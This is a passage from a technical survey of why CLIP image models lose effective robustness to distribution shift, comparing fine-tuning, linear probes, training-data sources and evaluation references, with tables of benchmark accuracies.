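Here w is the correct overall weighting of the inputs, k is the number of features, φ measures how wrong the last layer is at the start, and ε is the error of the pre-trained features. θ is the largest angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The limit applies at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. It is uninformative if the features are poor, because a large ε makes the right-hand side negative.

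Kumar and colleagues then compared the two methods on real networks. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% OOD accuracy and linear probing averaged 66.2%, although fine-tuning was about two points better in-distribution. When they used the OOD test data to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

Their results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 trained on all of ImageNet's labels help separate distortion from other causes. The zero-shot row below comes from *The Geometry of Robustness*.

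| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 77.6% | +6.4 |
| Full probe | 79.7% | 69.7% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 70.6% | +1.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.7% | 71.5% | 40.5% | 27.8% | 52.4% | +0.6 |

Distortion cannot explain the probe's losses, because a probe's features are frozen. On ImageNetV2, the probe loses 5.1 points of ρ, compared with 5.8 for the fine-tuned model. On the three other sets, the probe loses only about a quarter as much accuracy as the fine-tuned model. Distortion may explain much of the fine-tuned model's additional loss, but the amount depends on the fine-tuning method. The fine-tuned model in *The Geometry of Robustness* reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but lost only about half as much on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

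The theory also leaves out ImageNet-only cues, because it assumes that one set of weights gives the right answers on both training and shifted inputs. Under this assumption, a linear probe on perfect pre-trained features has no OOD error.

Direct measurements support the theory only in part. On Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move. The evidence for the theory's conditions is stronger. Fine-tuning beat the probe when the pre-trained features were worse (71% against 66% OOD accuracy on Living-17) and when the two test sets were very similar (92.3% against 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1).

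Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for changes inside CLIP. In many zero-shot CLIP models, a few features have values far above the average. These extreme values can be detected by high kurtosis, the average fourth power of the features' standardised values, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Fine-tuning the models on ImageNet lowered their kurtosis, and networks trained only on ImageNet had kurtosis close to 3. Kurtosis also closely followed ρ in models whose weights lay between those of the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions. Falling kurtosis is a useful warning sign of lost robustness but probably not the cause, because a linear probe loses robustness even though its encoder keeps all its extreme features.

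Feature distortion remains a common explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also attributes the loss of robustness to changes in the feature directions that represent meaningful concepts, and restricts fine-tuning to protect those directions.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether this forgetting causes the loss of robustness. They took a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped to 39%. They repeated the training with ImageNet pictures mixed in, a method called replay. The network finished with 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but it kept no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than it had without replay.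 Using up to 100 batches of ImageNet pictures for each batch of CIFAR-10 did not help either.

Preserving an old skill is therefore not enough to preserve robustness, at least for this small network and mild shift. Replay might preserve more robustness in a model like CLIP, whose pre-training data contain sketches and paintings that ImageNet lacks.

Forgetting seems more important when the new dataset is small. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each set. Their score is the average change in accuracy, so it measures relative robustness (τ), not effective robustness (ρ). The table gives the results for ViT-B/16 models that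 were trained on ImageNet between pre-training and this fine-tuning. LAION-2B is a public collection of two billion image-text pairs.

| Pre-training | Average OOD accuracy before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, 1.28 million images | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K labels, 14 million images | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
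| CLIP, LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The CLIP models were the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust afterwards. None of the supervised models that Hwang and colleagues tested lost robustness so sharply. The amount of pre-training data also matters among CLIP models. ViT-B/32 models that went straight from CLIP training to the benchmark lost an average of 7.3 points when pre-trained on 100 million image-text pairs, 23.8 when pre-trained on 400 million and 33.0 when pre-trained on two billion.

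The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a low learning rate, the drop for the LAION-2B model in the table shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8, so large-scale pre-training does not inevitably lead to a 38-point drop. The two CLIP models still came last among the ViT-B/16 models with these settings.

Hwang and colleagues separated forgetting from the learning of ImageNet-only cues by fine-tuning the same models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The models had already learned from 1.28 million training images from the same source, so the validation images should have taught them few new cues. The LAION-2B model nevertheless lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 16.2 on ImageNetV2, while the model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K lost 2.7 and 3.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet raises a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNetV2,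 so the LAION-2B model's loss is a different kind of harm from the usual decline in ρ.

The collapse also differs from the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory, which arises because the last layer starts out wrong. Hwang and colleagues' models started with either a last layer already fitted to ImageNet or CLIP's text-based classifier, and they still collapsed. The collapse still required changes to the encoder, since linear probes on the two CLIP models in the table lost only 2.0 points. Hwang and colleagues found an especially large change in one layer of the sixth block, but freezing that layer made the collapse worse.

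### Discarding the category names

Few-shot probes have a problem of their own, because they ignore the text encoder's vectors for the categories and start from random weights. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested what happens if the probe starts from the text vectors instead. They also tried adding a penalty for moving away from those vectors. With wₖ for the probe's weights for category k and tₖ for its text vector, the penalty is

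Σₖ λₖ ‖tₖ − wₖ‖²

The strength λₖ is higher for categories whose labelled images the text vector already classifies well. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16 with eight labelled images per class.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.7% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 74.0% |
| Probe, random start | 56.6% | 47.2% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 47.1% |
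| Probe, text start | 68.5% | 60.1% | 42.8% | 42.4% | 71.7% |
| Probe, text start and penalty | 71.8% | 64.1% | 47.7% | 48.4% | 76.7% |

Most of the loss comes from starting with random weights. With 16 images per class, the average loss on the four shifted sets was 16.8 points from a random start and 3.5 points from the text vectors. Many sets of weights can fit eight or sixteen images, so the starting point strongly affects the result. It matters less as labels increase. Across 11 datasets, starting from the text vectors instead of random weights added 30.9 points of ordinary test accuracy with one image per class and 6.8 points with 16.

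Discarding the class names does not fully explain the loss of effective robustness. The text-start probe in the table has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as the zero-shot classifier but is less accurate on all four shifted sets. Training on a few labelled images therefore reduced accuracy under distribution shift even when it started from a good classifier.

The category names can also serve as training examples. In *Multimodality Helps Unimodality*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on 16 images per class together with captions containing the class name, which works because CLIP encodes images and texts in the same space. Compared with a probe trained only on the images, this raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 34.8% to 47.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 58.4% to 76.4% on ImageNet-R. The new probe also beat their zero-shot classifier on every test set, so adding the names prevented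 the loss of accuracy on shifted images. It prevented only part of the decline in ρ, however. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 7.0 points for the zero-shot classifier and 4.0 for the new probe, because accuracy rose faster on ImageNet than on ImageNetV2.

Text can help even when the encoder never learned from captions. *Better Together* (2025) reports that probes on DINOv2 were much more robust on the same four shifted sets when the probes were also trained on text data, with one, two, four and eight images per class.

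With full supervision, a good starting classifier seems to matter less. Andreassen and colleagues trained a BiT model on all of CIFAR-10 but kept its pre-trained last layer, mapping the pre-training categories to CIFAR-10's. The model's effective robustness ρ still vanished, and penalizing movement away from the original weights did not help.

### Training time and number of labels

Andreassen and colleagues' curve and Radford and colleagues' curve measure different things, although they look alike. Andreassen and colleagues varied how long a model trained on a fixed set of labelled images, while Radford and colleagues varied the number of labelled images and trained a classifier to completion on each set. A model halfway through training on ImageNet may already have trained on all 1.28 million images, whereas a finished 16-shot classifier has trained on only 16,000.

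The curves also begin differently, because CLIP has a working classifier and a high ρ with zero labels, while a new last layer is no better than guessing at the start of training and has a ρ near zero.

Some evidence links the effects of longer training and more labels. Both curves end at the model fully trained on all the labels, where ρ on ImageNetV2 is close to zero. Both decline as ImageNet accuracy rises, even with frozen features. Networks without pre-training show neither decline, because they have no effective robustness to lose, even with shorter training or a smaller training set. A plausible common cause is that longer training and more labels both fit the classifier more closely to ImageNet.

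But using fewer labels does not have the same effect as stopping training early. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on small subsets of ImageNet's training set, using fewer images per class lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data did not eliminate the drop.

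## Does the zero-shot advantage come from the pre-training data or the training method?

Training on ImageNet's labels explains how CLIP loses effective robustness (ρ), but not how it gained any. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the source and number of its training images, its use of language and its loss function. Fang and colleagues examined these differences separately and concluded that the source of the images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Other groups then asked which images matter, and whether CLIP does well on drawings only because it trained on millions of them.

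### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Networks trained on random subsets of ImageNet | None |
| Language during training | Captions and labels compared on the same images | None |
| Language at test time | More than a hundred ways of writing the category captions | No more than random guessing adds |
| Contrastive loss | Self-supervised models trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
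| Source of the training images | Training on other photographs from Flickr, with almost no use of language | Close to CLIP's |

Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments for the effect of the number of images, including Taori and colleagues' experiment with subsets of ImageNet, and did not run a new one.

CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar features for matching items and different features for the rest. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR also use a contrastive loss, but they match altered copies of the same image and don't use captions. Models trained this way on ImageNet had little or no ρ. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image without a contrastive loss, had somewhat more ρ but still much less than CLIP, and the reason is unknown.

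### Captions and labels for the same images

Many of ImageNet's pictures come from Flickr, where photographs have titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues recovered this text for 463,622 ImageNet training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the category name for 94% of the images. They then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder with CLIP's loss on the captions and, separately, as an ordinary classifier on the labels.

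| Training | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 7.9% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 15.8% | 21.6% | 10.8% |

The caption-trained model is most fairly compared with the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images, because their ImageNet accuracy is close to its own. It is slightly ahead of them on ObjectNet, behind on ImageNet-Sketch, and has no clear advantage on the other two sets. Language training on ImageNet images therefore did not produce CLIP's robustness.

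Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already trained on 400 million captions, and trained only a new image encoder to match it. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but ρ did not increase.

All these models are much less accurate than CLIP, so language might still help stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) compared more accurate ones. When the quantity and diversity of the data were held equal, models trained with image-text losses were less robust than ordinary classifiers. The study measured robustness by average OOD accuracy instead of distance from a baseline line, but its results also show no sign that language helps.

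### Almost no language, but different images

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the images of a dataset that makes CLIP robust and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs:

1. Train an image encoder with SimCLR on the photographs alone.
2. Search each title and description for the names of ImageNet categories and their synonyms. Keep a photograph only if exactly one category matches. This leaves 1.7 million labelled images, 11% of the total.
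3. Fine-tune the encoder on these labels as an ordinary classifier.

The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, respectively. The two had similar ρ, even though the classifier used no language model and got its labels from a plain text search.

This result also qualifies the last section's findings on labels. The classifier learned from more labelled images than ImageNet contains, but it remained robust because those images were not ImageNet's. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained only on JFT's labels can match CLIP's ρ. The loss of effective robustness seems to come from fitting a model to ImageNet's images rather than from using labels.

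How the images were selected probably matters more than which website they came from. YFCC-15M's images come from Flickr, but so do more than a third of ImageNet's training images. Annotators vetted ImageNet's images, whereas YFCC-15M contains whatever people uploaded with an English title or description.

### More sources do not always help

Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but their experiments compare only a few datasets. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on data from six sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. The sources were Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

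No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit the highest ρ on ObjectNet, while all six sources gave about the same line on ImageNetV2. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) likewise found that neither LAION nor OpenAI's own data made CLIP more robust to every kind of visual change.

Training on a mix of two sources produced less robust models than training on the better source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION had a ρ between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same line as the smaller mix. Nguyen and colleagues could predict this line without training on the mix by averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source.

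They explain this with a model of two categories, similar to the one that Miller and colleagues used to explain the baseline line. In each data source, the categories differ along some direction θ. A classifier trained on a source with direction θ has an accuracy of

Φ( K · s · cos(θ_test, θ) )

on a test set with direction θ_test. Here s measures how clearly the test set's categories differ, and K depends on the amount of training data and the training method. The cosine is larger when the training source resembles the test set. K is the same for both test sets, so it cancels when one compares them:

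Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) / Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = [ s_OOD · cos(θ_OOD, θ) ] / [ s_ID · cos(θ_ID, θ) ]

Adding more data from the same source moves a classifier along its line, and only changing the source puts it on a different line. The direction for a mixture of two sources is the weighted average of their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues proved that the slope of the mixture's line lies between the slopes for the separate sources.

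These results show that "diversity" is too vague an explanation for CLIP's robustness. Adding a data source improves robustness on a given test set if the source resembles that test set more than it resembles ImageNet. Adding a source can still raise accuracy, so the results don't justify using smaller datasets.

### Removing the images most like the test sets

If resemblance matters this much, CLIP's advantage may simply come from having the test images, or close copies of them, in its web data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION had an accuracy of 35% on test sketches with no similar image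 in LAION and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

This correlation does not prove that the similar images cause the high accuracy, so the researchers removed them and trained new models. They measured similarity with the image features of an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that picture. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. To save computation, they started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. They also added ImageNet's training images to it.

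| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points when the closest matches to the sketches were missing from its pre-training data. It still scored about 30 points higher than the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so close matches explain a small part of its advantage. The method for finding matches could have missed some because it relied on one CLIP model's similarity scores, but a second, larger CLIP model gave closely correlated scores.

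In this experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included ImageNet's labels in pre-training by captioning the added ImageNet images with their category names, such as "a photo of a goldfish". This raised accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet, and slightly on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Measured against the ImageNetV2 baseline, ρ fell only from 5.0 to 3.9 points, whereas fine-tuning on ImageNet after pre-training usually removes nearly all of it.

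### Training without drawings and other renditions

Deleting the closest matches leaves many other drawings in the data, so Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, counting an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort all 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision. This produced one dataset of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions.

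Many test sets were also mixed. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore also made cleaned versions of the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned sets for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
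| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but about equally accurate on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs are unlikely to eliminate it. The researchers did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so some of the loss could come from missing object categories instead of the missing style, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

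Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the model trained on natural images was much closer to ImageNet-trained models than CLIP usually is. On the photographic test sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), it was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but none of its advantage on photographs.

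These results are compatible with the measurements in the 2023 pruning study, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present them as a challenge to it. Using their classifiers, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned data, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. The pruned dataset lacked close matches to the test sketches but still contained more than 11 million renditions. CLIP therefore needs drawings in its training data to classify drawings well, but it does not need near-copies of the test drawings. Only the pruning study's broader conclusion, that CLIP had learned more generalisable features from large and diverse data, has to be narrowed.

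### New styles and new combinations

The remaining drawings could help in two ways. A model might learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats, or learn to recognise sketches in general from paintings and clip art. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on natural photographs, mainly from ImageNet-Captions, and added pictures from DomainNet, which has 345 categories in several styles. They always tested the models on sketches of the same held-out categories, whose photographs were in the training data. The "other styles" in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

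| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2% |
| Sketches of categories outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of categories outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the held-out categories | 44.3% |

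CLIP scored 19.5% when trained only on photographs and 44.3% when its training data included sketches of the tested objects. Adding images in other styles, but no sketches, closed a little under half of this gap. Also adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about 70% of it. CLIP can therefore generalise to a new style to some extent, and does better if its training data includes other objects in that style.

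Surprisingly, sketches of other DomainNet categories did not help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns to assign any sketch to one of the categories it saw as sketches in training. Those categories were among the possible answers in the test, so this shortcut led to mistakes. Sketches of objects outside DomainNet could not cause this problem, because their categories were not possible answers.

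This may explain why pruning LAION did so little harm. Kempf and colleagues compare the pruned data to their own setting with many styles and sketches of unrelated objects. The comparison is plausible but not exact, because the pruning used a similarity threshold instead of removing whole categories, so some sketches of the tested categories may have remained.

Generalisation failed for quick doodles. When the training data included all the other styles, the model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other categories. Removing style words such as "sketch" from the captions did not help. Inside the image encoder, doodles shared fewer features and active neurons with other pictures of the same object. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned about an object from photographs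 did little to help it classify doodles of that object.

In these experiments, CLIP models were consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers, which seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' result. Kempf and colleagues attribute the difference to richer captions but did not test this directly. The added DomainNet pictures had only template captions such as "an image of a dog", so any benefit from rich captions would have to come from those on the photographs. Kempf and colleagues cite *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), which found that more descriptive captions help. However, that paper studied robustness when some categories have far fewer training examples than others, not when test pictures come from a new source. Language may have a modest effect, but the evidence that the choice of images matters is much stronger.

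### What robust CLIP models have in common

Crabbé and colleagues compared 39 models to find which internal properties accompany robustness. The CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions are a useful control because they learned from language but are not robust.

Many robust CLIP models have the extreme feature values described in the last section, but the ImageNet-Captions models do not, so these values probably result from the training data and not from language training. Extreme values can indicate robustness, but a model can be robust without them. Fine-tuned CLIP models also lack them, yet most still had some ρ when Crabbé and colleagues averaged over five shifted sets.

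Two other properties of robust CLIP models also appear in ImageNet-Captions models, which lack that robustness. The first is a "privileged direction", a single combination of features with an unusually strong influence on the category scores. The second is that zero-shot CLIP models represent more human concepts, such as objects, materials and textures. Crabbé and colleagues tested 1,197 concepts and counted a concept if some direction in the model's features reliably separated pictures with it from pictures without it. Two of the three ImageNet-Captions models also had high counts. Language training thus seems to give a model a richer set of concepts without making it more robust.

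### Covering a style or generalising to it

A CLIP model can be robust to sketches because its training data included them, or because it can recognise them after training on other kinds of picture. Effective robustness does not distinguish between these explanations. Only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, so ρ on ImageNet-Sketch compares a model trained on millions of drawings with models trained on very few.

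CLIP's advantage on renditions comes mainly from training data that covers their styles. CLIP generalises to new drawings, and often to new objects, in a style it was trained on, but much less to a style missing from its training data. Its poor result on MNIST's handwritten digits fits this pattern.

The advantage on photographs is harder to explain. Web collections may include the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet, much as they include drawings, but nobody has retrained CLIP without such pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as the domain of a set like ImageNet-A. The advantage also depends on using ImageNet as the ID test set, since Crabbé and colleagues cite a comparison in which no model stood out when YFCC pictures were used instead.

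Someone who wants to sort clip art can use a model that does well only because it trained on similar pictures. That reliance on similar training data matters for images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new scientific instrument. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is little evidence of how a model will do on such images, and tests of unfamiliar styles are hard to build because web-trained models have probably trained on most existing ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes making CLIP forget a style before testing it on that style. This avoids retraining the model from scratch, but the result is meaningful only if CLIP forgets the style completely.

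## Does the advantage depend on which test set counts as in-distribution?

Effective robustness (ρ) compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy that its ImageNet score predicts. For a model trained on ImageNet, that score measures accuracy on images like its training data, but for zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet is already a new source of images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this mismatch exaggerates the robustness of zero-shot models. When they also accounted for accuracy on images like each model's own training data, most of the advantage disappeared.

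### Changing the reference reverses the result

Suppose model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on a test set of web photographs. Model B, trained on web photographs, scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on the web photographs. Both score 45% on a third set. If ImageNet is the reference, A loses 15 points on the third set and B gains 5, so B looks more robust. The ranking reverses if the web photographs are the reference.

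Shi and colleagues found the same reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the collection of Flickr photographs that Fang and colleagues had used. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the line through the YFCC models was higher, except at very low accuracies. The line through the ImageNet models was mostly higher when they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on a YFCC test set instead.

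The reversal occurs even without language or zero-shot classification. On CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet classifiers had an average ρ of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the reference. With ImageNet as the reference, they looked less robust than models trained on CIFAR-10. In each case, the models not trained on the reference data seemed more robust because their low accuracy on the reference set lowered their predicted OOD accuracy.

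### Using two references at once

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two reference sets, one for each source of training data. With x for accuracy on ImageNet and y for accuracy on the web test set, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit( w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b )

On the logit scale, the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. If the two weights are equal, models A and B from the example have the same predicted accuracy under shift, and neither looks more robust.

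YFCC and LAION have captions but no category labels, so the researchers made a test set from each in three steps:

1. Search each image's text for the names of ImageNet categories, using the tags for YFCC and the whole caption for LAION.
2. Keep an image only if exactly one category matches.
3. For each category with at least 100 such images, hold out 50 from training.

This gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 categories and 20,400 LAION images in 408 categories. All comparisons use only the categories that the relevant test sets share.

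Fitting a plane also requires many models with different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained networks on 5% to 50% of each dataset, on the full datasets, and on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION. For LAION they used a random sample of 15 million pairs. Some of the ImageNet models were CLIP models trained on captions such as "A photo of a goldfish", so the difference between the groups was not simply whether they used CLIP's training method. The table gives the average ρ over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

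| Comparison | Training data | Models | ρ, ImageNet as only reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 13 | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Both | 54 | +0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Both | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

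The ImageNet models have a negative ρ in the one-reference column because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all the models in each comparison, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet models. The gap between groups is therefore more informative than either group's value. It shrinks from 11.0 points to almost zero between LAION and ImageNet models, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 between YFCC and ImageNet models.

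The plane also predicts OOD accuracy better, as the r² values show:

| OOD test set | YFCC, one reference | YFCC, two references | LAION, one reference | LAION, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Adding a second predictor can never lower r² in this kind of fit, so the small increases mean little by themselves, but the increase from 0.216 to 0.982 is too large to dismiss. ImageNet accuracy alone barely predicts how a mixed group of ImageNet and LAION models will do on ImageNet-R, with an average error of 9.2 points. With both references, the average error is 1.3 points.

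A close fit still does not prove that the groups are equally robust. If the ImageNet models and the LAION models follow two nearly parallel lines, a plane will fit both groups whatever the reason for the gap between them, because any two parallel lines lie in a common plane. Models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION provide a better test. When Shi and colleagues left these models out of the fit, the plane still predicted their accuracy with an average error of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The plane therefore captures more than the gap between the two groups, but it is less reliable on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

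### Downloaded and fine-tuned models

The researchers also tested models they had not used in the fit. These included OpenCLIP models, which come from an open reproduction of CLIP, and SLIP models, which combine CLIP's training with the self-supervised method SimCLR. They also fine-tuned their own CLIP models on all of ImageNet, either in the ordinary way or with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

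| Model | Pre-training data | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | LAION-400M | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| Another group's CLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +5.35 | −1.34 |
| SLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.29 | +2.01 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.30 | +1.63 |
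| WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.29 | +4.68 |

On average, the second reference removes most of the apparent robustness of every zero-shot model, but there are large exceptions on individual test sets. The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M keep a ρ of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8. They were trained on about 27 times as many pairs as the LAION models that define the plane, so applying the plane to them is probably extrapolation. On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION models keep a ρ of 7.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.2 after WiSE-FT.

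Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as their training distribution. SLIP uses SimCLR, which trains on altered copies of the images, and WiSE-FT averages weights, which changes a model without using any data.

### What should the second reference control for?

The method works only if researchers know what each model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so nobody outside the company can hold out a matching test set. The results for YFCC and LAION make it likely that OpenAI's CLIP would also lose most of its advantage, but they do not measure the size of that loss.

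Another weakness is that the labels come from captions, which can mention a goldfish that is not in the picture or leave out the main object. Random errors would lower every model's accuracy, and the fit can partly adjust for that. Systematic errors are a greater problem because CLIP learned which pictures people describe with which words, so it may do better on these test sets for reasons that have little to do with recognising objects. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labels could improve the test sets.

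A web test set may also contain the kinds of images that the OOD sets are meant to introduce as unfamiliar. LAION contains many drawings and other renditions, so the LAION test set probably includes some. Accuracy on it would then partly measure how well a model recognizes drawings, and controlling for that accuracy would remove some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch tests. This could be why the second reference makes a much bigger difference for LAION than for YFCC on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

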